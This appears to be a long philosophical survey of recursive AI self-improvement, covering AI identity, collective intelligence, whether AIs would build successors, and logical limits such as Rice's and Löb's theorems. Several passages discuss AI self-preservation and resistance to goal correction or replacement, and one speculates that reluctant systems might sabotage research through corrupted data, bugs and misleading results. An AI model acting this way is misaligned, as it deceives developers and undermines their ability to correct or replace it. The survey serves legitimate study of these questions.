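An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or searching files. Suppose an agent writes itself a better search program. The model's weights, or parameters, don't change, so the model persists without improving. The combination of the model and its tools does improve. If someone deletes the search program, the gain disappears, and if someone gives the program to another agent, that agent gains too.

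In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of a person who relies on it constantly. On that view, an agent that writes a new program and relies on it in the same way has improved its own mind. On a stricter view, it has only built a better tool, like an astronomer who builds a better telescope. On either view, the new program may help the agent write the next one, so the improvement can be recursive.

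### What a language model's "I" refers to

Retraining a language model changes its weights, but it is less clear whether the same system improves, because philosophers disagree about what the system is. They have taken up this question in the last two years mainly to work out who or what, if anyone, people are talking to when they use a chatbot, and whether it could have interests. The main answers differ widely on what happens to the system when the weights change.

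| Candidate | What it is | What retraining does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A design together with a set of weights | Produces a different model |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | Ends it, once the hardware loads the new weights |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | Leaves it as it was, since it belongs to the old model |
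| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | Lets it continue, if the new model takes over the conversation |
| Persona | A character that the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant | Lets it continue, if the new weights produce the same character |

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, defends the thread as the thing we talk to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his reasons for choosing it over the model or the hardware. A model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. As for hardware, a company may send one message to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and each server may handle many conversations at once. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison of a thread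 to a website's shopping cart, which is real and lasts throughout a visit although no single computer has to hold it. A thread can also survive a change of model halfway through a conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. He calls the apparent partner in the conversation an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript passes from step to step. A language model processes text in small units called tokens, and for each token it stores vectors that summarize what it has computed so far. It uses these vectors to predict later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, they form 64,000 links between the first 100 tokens and the prediction at the 101st,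 and each link carries 128 numbers.

That is a lot of information, but the same model could recompute essentially all of it from the transcript, so Birch could say that it adds nothing independent. For self-improvement, it matters more that these links exist only within a conversation. An instance can become better informed during a conversation, but nothing it learns is saved in the weights.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan doubts that there is one correct answer to what counts as the same system. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he suggests that the "I" in a chatbot's output can refer to different things in different sentences. If a user mentions something the chatbot wrote in another window, the chatbot might reasonably deny having said it, in which case "I" refers to something confined to one conversation. But suppose the chatbot responds to a correction by saying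 that it is still learning and that the exchange will help it improve. Only later training could make use of the exchange, so this "I" has to refer to something that outlasts the conversation and improves. Since retraining changes the weights, that something is a line of models.

A shared persona might make such a line of models count as one system. *The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent places to draw an AI's boundary. If a company trains each new model to have the character of the last, one could say that a single character has become more intelligent. Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, but their two proposals tie the persona to a running instance or to a model, so a retrained model would presumably be a new individual.

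There is also evidence that an AI model's character is fragile. After researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code, the models behaved in a broadly "evil" way in unrelated conversations. Retraining a model for one skill can thus change its whole character. This gives some support to the claim that self-improvement may replace the mind that attempts it. However, the damage came from what the researchers trained the models to do, and the models had not become more intelligent.

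### New models and whole laboratories

When an old model designs a new one from scratch, the two are clearly not numerically identical. After Conitzer's test there were two systems, the commercial AI and the small model it had trained. Methods, code and data persist in such a case, along with a record of which model made which. If the new model is better, the lineage improves. The old model gains nothing unless it can use its successor, in which case it resembles the agent with the better search program.

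The companies that build AI are a mixture of all these cases. A laboratory consists of people, computers and many AI agents, some of which write software for the next model. Its staff leave and its models go out of date, but it remains the same organisation because it counts as one in law and in its own records. It improves if it gets better at producing better models, even if none of its researchers becomes cleverer. Under the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, the company is the "self", and it does persist. But companies have long improved the tools they use to make their products.

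Several critics of the singularity think that intelligence has always grown in collectives. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued against Chalmers that intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world through a body, and so could not explode inside an isolated machine. He argued that superhuman intelligence would instead emerge from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the global brain.

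Chalmers replied that if a body and a culture are essential, engineers can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its environment along with its brain. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an explosion, because values require a rich environment. Chalmers answered that an AI with such an environment would not have this problem. His answers count against the claim that an explosion could only happen in isolation. But Chalmers grants that simulating the environment may take more resources, and a robot that learns by handling real objects has to wait for the objects to move. Heylighen's point may therefore limit the speed of an explosion, but his global brain would itself be a superhuman intelligence.

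Chalmers also stresses speed in his reply to Hanson, who had remarked that cultural progress and rising IQ scores would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculates that at three IQ points per decade, people would gain 90 points in three centuries. He counts that as AI+ at best, and he sees little reason to expect that within centuries culture will make communities as superior to ours as we are to mice.

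François Chollet, the software engineer who later devised the first ARC test, took the argument further in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He wrote that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in the books, tools and institutions of our civilization. He added that no individual human has designed anything more intelligent than a human, and that if superhuman AI arrives, civilization as a whole will have created it. Yudkowsky replied the same year in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He compared humans with other primates, a comparison he later repeated with Soares, and credited the difference to the human brain.

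Both of them have a point. A chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn algebra, so the brain must matter, but a human raised without any culture wouldn't learn it either. Even if Chollet is right about where human intelligence comes from, an AI could use the same source. Companies train language models on an enormous share of what people have written, and any number of copies of a model can use it at once. An AI that relied on civilization could therefore improve much faster than civilization has, unless it had to wait for people to produce new knowledge.

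The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a collective explosion in more detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. For example, one service might search for better training methods while others designed chips or tested new models for faults. Developing AI consists of tasks like these, so the services could together automate it and improve one another. The technology would then improve recursively without any agent that rewrites itself. Drexler accepts a large and rapid rise in machine intelligence, and denies only that it requires a single agent with aims of its own.

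Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a newer version in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of one giant mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", and argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not have to understand the economy they helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can already copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine the results.

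Evans and colleagues also claim that a reasoning model is a kind of society on the inside. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study by two of them and other researchers. It examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often took the form of a debate, in which the models raised different points of view and checked them against each other. To test whether the debate helped, the researchers prompted and strengthened the conversational style, and concluded that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. In a further experiment, they rewarded simpler models only for correct answers, and those models also began to reason more conversationally.

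The experiment gives good evidence that argument helps these models reason. But one set of weights produced all the voices in each debate. If a single model can generate its own criticism, it may depend less on other systems than a human thinker depends on colleagues. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the view that good reasoning has the form of a discussion than for the forecast that an intelligence explosion will involve billions of separate minds.

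None of these writers refutes an intelligence explosion in Chalmers' sense. Heylighen and Drexler describe other routes to superhuman intelligence, and Evans and colleagues think an explosion has already begun. Chollet denies that there will be one, but his claim that intelligence is collective doesn't establish this, since a collective could in principle improve at an increasing rate. These writers do reinforce the difficulty with Chalmers' "Let AI₀ be us", which is that a single AI that took over its own development would have to match a whole community, not just its best researcher.

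### What a lineage lacks

In the picture of a lone mind improving itself, one set of aims directs the whole process, but in a lineage the aims may change from one generation to the next. Suppose a program designed to cure diseases builds a better researcher, which builds a better one still. The tenth generation will have the aim of curing diseases only if every designer before it passes the aim on, and the table of memories and traits above shows how quickly small losses add up. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will pursue the goals of the first AI in its line therefore has to explain how those goals are preserved.

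A collective may not have a common purpose even at a single moment. Evans and colleagues welcome this, and want AI systems with different values to check one another, as courts and governments do. But AI systems could also be more united than any human organisation, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model with the same trained character. Even so, copies of a present-day model have no access to each other's conversations unless someone connects them. Shanahan contrasts today's systems with Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*, who can tell her human lover that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time.

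If a single mind is improving itself, it is also easy to explain why the process would continue. Whatever a mind wants, more intelligence will probably help it succeed, so it has a reason to make itself more intelligent. If the more intelligent system is a different one, this reasoning applies only if the new system will want the same things or the old system cares about it for some other reason. Whether a system has a reason to build a successor may therefore depend largely on what it considers itself to be. Hendrycks suggests that an AI that identified only with its currently running process might regard a move to another server as death and every copy of itself as a rival. Such an AI would be unlikely to design its replacement willingly. For now, however, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to build the next model, and they have their own reasons to do so whatever the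 current model would prefer.

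## Whether a system would have reason to make a smarter successor

Chalmers thinks that if anything stops an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation. Machines more intelligent than any human might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they realize that successors would not be in their interests.

If a system had no reason to make a smarter successor, that would be a motivational defeater, which would leave Chalmers' premises untouched. But anyone who predicts that an explosion will actually happen has to explain why each system would use its ability to continue it. The usual explanation comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system the same few "drives". One is to improve itself, because a more capable system is more likely to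 achieve its goal. Another is to preserve its goals. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Omohundro reasoned that a system has a better chance of achieving its goal if its future versions pursue the same one. For example, a machine built to cure diseases will cure fewer of them if its goal changes to collecting stamps.

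Philosophers, including Gallow in *Instrumental Convergence?*, often list the drive to become smarter alongside the drive to preserve one's goals. These drives conflict if becoming smarter might change a system's goals.

### Salib's argument

The law professor Peter Salib thinks this conflict would lead most AI systems that could improve themselves to hold back. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard argument that superhuman AI would endanger humans and applies it to an AI that is thinking of building something smarter than itself:

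1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, a system will usually find it useful to acquire resources and keep itself running. A more capable system with different goals is therefore a danger to a less capable one.
3. Making sure that a more capable system has the goals its maker intends is hard, and about as hard for an AI as for humans.
4. So an AI that makes a smarter successor runs the same risk as humans who make a smarter AI.
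5. An AI able to improve itself would probably recognize this risk before it knew how to avoid it.
6. It would therefore probably not improve itself until it had found a way to preserve its goals.

Premise 1 is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Salib assumes premises 1 and 2 and argues for premises 3 and 5. He adds that words like "fear" and "want" can be metaphors here, since the argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had such attitudes.

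Salib argues that an AI may come into conflict with its successor even if it gives the successor a copy of its own objective. This matters for premise 3, where an AI might seem to have an advantage over humans, who can't write down exactly what they value. If an AI earns reward only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective earns reward only for the ones the successor makes, and the two will compete for steel. They would avoid this conflict if both earned reward for every paper clip in the world, but Salib expects developers to avoid such objectives, because rewarding a system for paper clips that others made would teach it very little.

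Copying the objective also fails if the AI has come to value something other than what its developers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests in a virtual world, where each chest took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the program still collected every key, though half were useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but its maker would regard it as a failure. To prevent this, the maker would have to locate its own real goals among billions of parameters, and Salib wrote that nobody could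 do that.

The key-collecting program was very simple, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would in a highly capable system. The language models that became broadly "evil" after learning to write insecure code are better evidence, because the change spread far beyond coding.

Salib argues that a system faces the same danger when it modifies itself as when it builds a new one, because what matters is whether its goals survive, not whether it remains the same system. If an AI values bending metal, becoming a system devoted to casting would not serve that goal, even if it were still the same AI. This seems right, since most parents would refuse a pill that made them cleverer but indifferent to their children, even if they were certain to survive taking it.

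A reader of the shorter version that Salib posted online suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps and keep backups, so that it could undo any change that went wrong. Salib replied that a system whose goals had changed would not want to change them back. That is a good reply if the altered system controls the backups. But the AI could leave an unaltered copy of itself in charge, and this would work as long as the altered system couldn't outwit the copy.

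For premise 5, Salib compares how difficult the relevant abilities are. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways. He thinks this knowledge is enough for the AI to see the danger. Improving itself also requires expertise in AI research, and preserving its goals is harder still, because most ways to build a more capable system would not preserve them. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

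A system could be excellent at AI research without having any idea of its own goals. Salib calls such systems a serious danger but doesn't count them as self-improving. They could still produce an intelligence explosion in Chalmers' sense, which requires only designers that build better designers.

### The odds at which improvement pays

Suppose a system expects to achieve 20 units of what it values if it stays as it is. A smarter successor would achieve 100 units if it kept the system's goals and none if it did not. If the chance of keeping the goals is p, making the successor yields 100p units on average. With these figures, that is more than 20 only if p is above 20%.

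| Situation | No improvement | Successor keeps the goals | Successor loses the goals | Improvement pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Rivals will overtake a system that stands still | 5 | 100 | 0 | 5% |
| The system can already achieve most of its goal | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| A successor with other goals also does damage | 20 | 100 | −50 | 47% |

The danger Salib describes is therefore not enough by itself to stop a system from improving itself. In the basic case, a system that thought its goals had an even chance of surviving would expect 50 units if it improved itself and 20 if it did nothing.

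But the system could also wait, and Salib expects it to. Suppose further research would raise the chance of keeping its goals from 50% to 90%, but the delay would lose it 10 units. Waiting then yields 90 − 10 = 80 units, which is better than improving at once. If the delay lost it 50 units because rivals were catching up, waiting would yield only 40, and the system would do better to improve immediately.

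Repeating the gamble can lead a system to accept the near-certain loss of its goals. Suppose each new generation achieves five times as much as the last but has only an even chance of keeping the same goals. Each step multiplies the expected total by 2.5, so a system that cared only about the expected total would approve of every step. After ten steps, the chance that the original goals had survived would be 1 in 1,024. A system would have more reason to stop if there were a limit to what it could achieve, as with the goal of eradicating ten particular diseases.

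### Judging changes by present goals

These calculations assume that a system judges the future by the goals it has now. Everitt and colleagues examined what happens if it doesn't. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and can also replace its own utility function, a rule that scores what happens from 0 to 1. They compared three types of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
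- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes it will go on acting as it does now whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change will affect its behaviour.

A realistic agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵏ · u(hₖ), summed over all future steps k

where u is its present utility function and hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The expectation allows for the fact that the modified agent will be the one choosing the later actions.

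Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it leaves itself alone, but only 10 if it stops caring about winning. Ignoring γ, the three agents would value the options as follows.

| Agent | Leave itself alone | Replace the utility function | Result |
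|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Is indifferent, so may make the change by accident |
| Realistic | 60 | 10 | Declines |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, it will never adopt one that chooses worse actions by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It can still change itself in harmless ways, such as by speeding up its computation. An agent therefore has Omohundro's drive to preserve its goals only if it can foresee what a change will do and judges the result by its present goals.

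The proof assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every modification, whereas the AI in Salib's argument has reason to worry because it doesn't know them. Everitt and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption is an important next step. Their agent also starts with the best possible policy, so no modification could improve its choices. The theorem therefore can't show how a system should weigh greater ability against a risk to its goals.

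Protecting a goal can hinder improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers an agent's expected score, so a realistic agent might modify itself to stop exploring. It could then be stuck with false beliefs about the world. It would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal.

### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Arguments like Omohundro's rely only on means-rationality, since they are supposed to work whatever the agent's ends are.

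Suppose a machine makes paper clips on Monday because that is its goal, drops the goal on Tuesday, and makes none on Wednesday. By Wednesday it no longer has the goal, so it isn't neglecting it. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't, just by abandoning a goal, fail to do something required by any goal it still has.

One could reply that the machine still had its goal when it decided to drop it, and that this was a terrible decision for paper clip production. The dispute is then about what having a goal means. Dropping the goal is a mistake if having it means caring now about how many paper clips there will ever be, but not if it only means pursuing paper clips for as long as one has the goal. Everitt's realistic agents care about the whole future by mathematical definition, so the theorem does not refute Southan and colleagues.

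An agent could have other reasons to keep a goal. In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a defender of the paper conceded that an agent that believes an action is wrong might have a reason not to become an agent that would do it. But an argument meant to cover every possible goal can't assume that agents have such moral beliefs.

If Southan and colleagues are right, Salib's argument is weaker for a system that modifies itself, but still applies to one that builds a separate successor. If a machine whose goal is to make paper clips builds a powerful machine that collects stamps, the first machine still has its original goal and now has a rival for its resources. So a system may have more reason to hesitate before building a successor than before changing itself, though not because only self-modification preserves its identity.

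A system might also care about more than its goals. Hendrycks proposes that an agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, including its own, and weight each individual's by how much of the agent's own pattern that individual carries. Suppose a system has a wellbeing of 10 and gives itself a weight of 1, and an upgrade would raise its wellbeing to 30. If the upgraded system had a weight of 0.5, its wellbeing would count for 15, which is more than 10, so the original would have reason to accept. At a weight of 0.2 it would count for only 6, and the original should refuse. An agent that gave everyone a weight of 1 would accept being replaced by a stranger that was better off.

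On this view, a system would welcome new abilities but resist losing its memories or character. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AI systems will come to have roughly these preferences. He cites research suggesting that as models become more capable, their preferences become more coherent and they resist arbitrary changes to their values. But a system that resists arbitrary changes to its values might still accept an opportunity to become smarter.

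### Improvements that leave goals alone

Several commenters on the online version of Salib's essay thought that an AI could improve itself a great deal without risking its goals. It could get faster processors and more memory, connect itself to a calculator and a search engine, or make temporary copies of itself and delete each one once its task was done. One commenter pointed out that people already take stimulants and practise reasoning techniques without much fear of becoming someone else.

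Salib agreed that such improvements carry less risk, but thought they were also less likely to transform what a system can do. He added that even a large gain in speed might change a system's priorities. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would struggle to deal with the slow world outside and would face very different choices from the original person. Copies could also cause problems, since large organizations often act in ways their members don't intend.

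Extra speed and temporary copies would also let a system do more research on preserving its goals. If the research succeeded, the system could make more fundamental changes, though it might never be able to prove that a smarter successor was safe. Salib concludes that AI systems are somewhat unlikely to improve themselves even once they can. But if safe improvements can help a system learn to preserve its goals, his argument supports only a delay of unknown length.

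### Rivals and developers

A system that would otherwise delay may have reason to go ahead if others do. Suppose two systems face the choice in the table above, and each thinks its goals have a 10% chance of surviving an improvement. Improvement then has an expected value of 10 units for each system. Standing still has an expected value of 20 units if the rival holds back but only 5 if the rival goes ahead, so each system should do what its rival does. Salib suggests in a note that AI development may have this structure, which game theorists call a stag hunt and in which restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other.

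He thinks AI systems might establish such trust more easily than people do. They could show each other their code or, if they are copies of the same program, predict each other's decisions. The first system able to improve itself would have no rival system. But sharing code helps only if the other system can tell from it what the first will do, and Salib himself thinks goals are hard to preserve partly because this is difficult.

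Competition also favours whichever systems are willing to take the risk. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of being willing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was. Chalmers considers the reply that one such system is enough, provided it greatly values creating more intelligent successors. He thinks this may well be correct if the system is the first machine to surpass human intelligence. If it comes later, existing machines might be able to stop it.

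All of this assumes that the AI decides whether to build a successor. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past the human level themselves, whatever existing systems would prefer. He speculates that reluctant systems might sabotage the work by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results. They would have an extra motive, because developers tend to shut down obsolete models. But sabotage would work only until the developers noticed it. A company that caught its model obstructing research could retrain or replace it.

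Developers and governments could decide to stop, and Chalmers counts this as a motivational defeater too. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent the creation of AI more intelligent than humans, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

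## Logical limits on inspecting and rewriting oneself

A system might be unable to improve itself even if it had every reason to and nobody tried to stop it. Some critics expect this because of theorems about what a program can know or build. Most of those theorems are beyond dispute, so the critics' objections depend on whether an intelligence explosion requires what each theorem rules out.

### Complete self-knowledge

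The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued in a commentary on Chalmers' article that designing something more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers doubted this, because engineers might copy a brain's physical structure by brute force, without much idea of why it works, and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike ours. Language models support this part of his reply, because their developers built them without a complete psychology and still can't explain much of what happens inside them.

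A more abstract version of the objection is that no mind could contain a full description of itself. The description would be part of the mind, so the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever. If this were right, Yudkowsky's seed AI would be impossible, because it would have to understand its own source code.

But a short text can get round the regress:

> Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

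Anyone who follows this instruction produces the whole instruction again. The quoted part gives only the half of the text outside the quotation marks, and the reader produces the other half by copying the quoted words without interpreting them.

The same trick works in the programming language Python, where this line prints itself:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text in single quotation marks is a template with a gap marked `%r`. The last command prints the template with a quoted copy of the template in the gap. Programmers call such a program a quine.

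The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, known as the recursion theorem. Let f be any computable procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. Then there is a program e such that

φₑ = φ_f(e)

where φₑ is the function that program e computes. In other words, e behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Suppose f turns any program x into one that prints the text of x. Then e behaves like a program that prints the text of e, so e is a quine. With other choices of f, e might count its own length, search its own code for errors or write out an altered copy. A programmer can therefore always include the step "get my own source code", and the theorem guarantees that a program containing this step exists.

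A program can even simulate its own behaviour for a limited number of steps, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) discuss in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Without the limit, it would simulate itself simulating itself and never finish. Simulating itself doesn't give the program a general ability to predict what it will do, because simulating a step normally takes longer than carrying it out. A program could also have a description of itself without understanding it, just as someone could own a complete record of her genome and have little idea how her body works.

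Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that today's deployed language models can read and control their own weights, which are far larger than the amount of text a model can take in at once. They also argue that because weights are numbers, not symbols, a model could refer to itself only approximately, with errors that build up. This seems wrong for a model on a digital computer, because its weights are a finite string of bits. A program can copy them exactly and an agent could read them a piece at a time, though working out what they do is much harder.

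### Von Neumann's threshold

A related suspicion is that a maker must always be more complex than what it makes, as a car factory is more complex than a car. If so, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. In the late 1940s, von Neumann designed an imaginary machine that avoids this. It floats among a large supply of spare parts and consists of

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine from a coded description;
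- a copier, B, which copies a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a tape that carries a description of A, B and C.

The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. It then has the constructor build a new A, B and C from the description, and attaches a copy of the tape to the result. The offspring can repeat the process. As in the quine, the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy.

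If the tape also describes an extra part, D, the machine builds an offspring that has D and is therefore more complex than the machine itself. The offspring passes D on to its own offspring. If accidents sometimes alter the description of D, the offspring inherit the alterations, and Darwinian evolution can begin.

Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata. Above that size, he wrote, construction "can become explosive". He had no measure of the relevant kind of complexity, which he described as "the potentiality to do things".

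His design answers the suspicion about makers, but it gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The machine cannot work out which D would be an improvement, so it depends on accidents or on someone else's design. Living things passed this threshold billions of years ago, and evolution took most of the time since then to produce an animal that designs machines.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI has a similar threshold, where a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate and evaluate its own workings. Their supporting proof covers self-contained programs that can deliberately change themselves in any way. They accept that passing the threshold would not guarantee better performance. The conjecture also doesn't apply to Good's ultraintelligent machine, which designs a different machine and so needs no description of itself.

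### Why no test recognises every improvement

A system that can read its own code still has to tell good changes from bad ones. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always finishes can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it. Being better than the present program is such a property if "better" depends only on behaviour.

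Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how any such test must fail. They imagine an AI system that proposes changes to itself and a gate, an automatic test that accepts or rejects each proposal. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the present program scores 0 and someone claims that the gate never makes a mistake. One can then write a candidate that does the following:

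1. It gets its own source code, which is possible by Kleene's theorem.
2. It runs the gate to find out whether the gate would accept it as a replacement.
3. If the gate would accept it, it outputs 0. If the gate would reject it, it outputs 1.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate. If it accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. If it rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

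Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, even if it only has to be right at least two-thirds of the time in each case. One could simulate every possible sequence of tosses, see which answer was more likely, and so build a gate that never errs. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Adding supervisors doesn't help either. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), any finite stack of computable checkers, each checking the one below, can do only what a single program could.

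*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses a similar theorem to argue that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if the system has to certify from the inside that it, or its successor, is generally intelligent. That may be so, but few proposals require such a certificate. A system that does better on 10,000 varied problems has good evidence of improvement, though no guarantee that it will do better on every problem it might meet.

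Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gets every case right, but it doesn't rule out proving that any particular change is an improvement. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and a proposed replacement calculates n(n + 1)/2. A short proof shows that the two give the same answer for every n, and for large n the replacement takes far fewer steps.

If a computer could simulate a human brain, as Chalmers thinks, then human engineers are subject to the same limit, yet they have improved programs for decades. A chain of successors can continue without finding every possible improvement, as long as someone can recognise enough of them.

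Practical tests avoid the theorem by setting limits. If a gate considers a fixed number of candidates and counts only what each does within a fixed number of steps, it can run them all and score them without error. The troublesome candidate then fails because it has to run the gate itself, which takes longer than the time allowed. But Moser and colleagues show that a time limit creates another problem. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, all too slowly for the test. If each new version solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve one of the others, the score rises while the total number of tasks the program can solve falls.

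| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test score rises with each version, so the gate accepts them all, even though the fifth can do only half of what the original could. Whether this is a loss depends on how much a slow answer is worth. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal this loss but not one that appeared only beyond the new limit.

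### The Gödel machine

Instead of testing changes, a system could insist on proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its environment and the utility it is supposed to maximize. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how it then works:

1. The initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs.
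2. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program, called *switchprog*, together with a proof that *switchprog* will achieve more utility than the present program will.
3. If it finds both, the machine replaces its program with *switchprog*. Until then, the first part carries on as before.

The replacement can differ from the old program in any respect, including how it searches for proofs, so the machine can get better at improving itself.

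In step 2, a replacement has to beat not only the present program but also anything better that program might find later if it stayed in place and kept searching. Suppose the machine's expected utility from keeping its present program is 100 units, including gains from later discoveries. A replacement worth 105 qualifies if the machine can prove that it is worth more than 100. If another performs very well in a thousand trials and seems to be worth 150, the machine still will not adopt it without such a proof.

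A Gödel machine therefore makes no bad changes if its axioms are true, but it misses good ones. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many. A program that tried every proof could list all the changes the gate would accept, but no program can list all the genuine improvements. Under the simple score above, replacing a program that runs forever with one that outputs 1 is an improvement. To list every such case, a program would have to recognise every program that never stops.

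The axioms cause a more practical difficulty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent of this kind has to assume how likely different environments are, and that even to learn from experience, it has to assume that its memory is reliable. If its assumptions about the weather are wrong, it could prove that a new program will predict the weather better when it won't.

In his commentary on Chalmers' article, Schmidhuber claimed that Gödel machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that the gap between the theory and its implementation gave him pause. Later self-modifying programs named after Gödel machines mostly rely on tests instead of proofs.

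### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

An agent that relies on proof faces a further difficulty when it wants to build another. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. It can't check all their decisions in advance, because if it could, it would gain little from a smarter successor. Instead, it needs a general reason to trust how the successor thinks.

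A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such a reason hard to find. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in it. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So T cannot prove that its proofs of φ are reliable unless it also proves φ itself.

The derivation uses another piece of self-reference. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

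1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".
2. Suppose T proves S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves S. Together with S, this gives a proof of φ in T.
3. By the assumption, φ follows. T can carry out this whole line of reasoning, so T proves "if T proves S, then φ".
4. But that is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can verify that it has proved S, and with the result of step 3 this gives φ.

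In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents that build other agents. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

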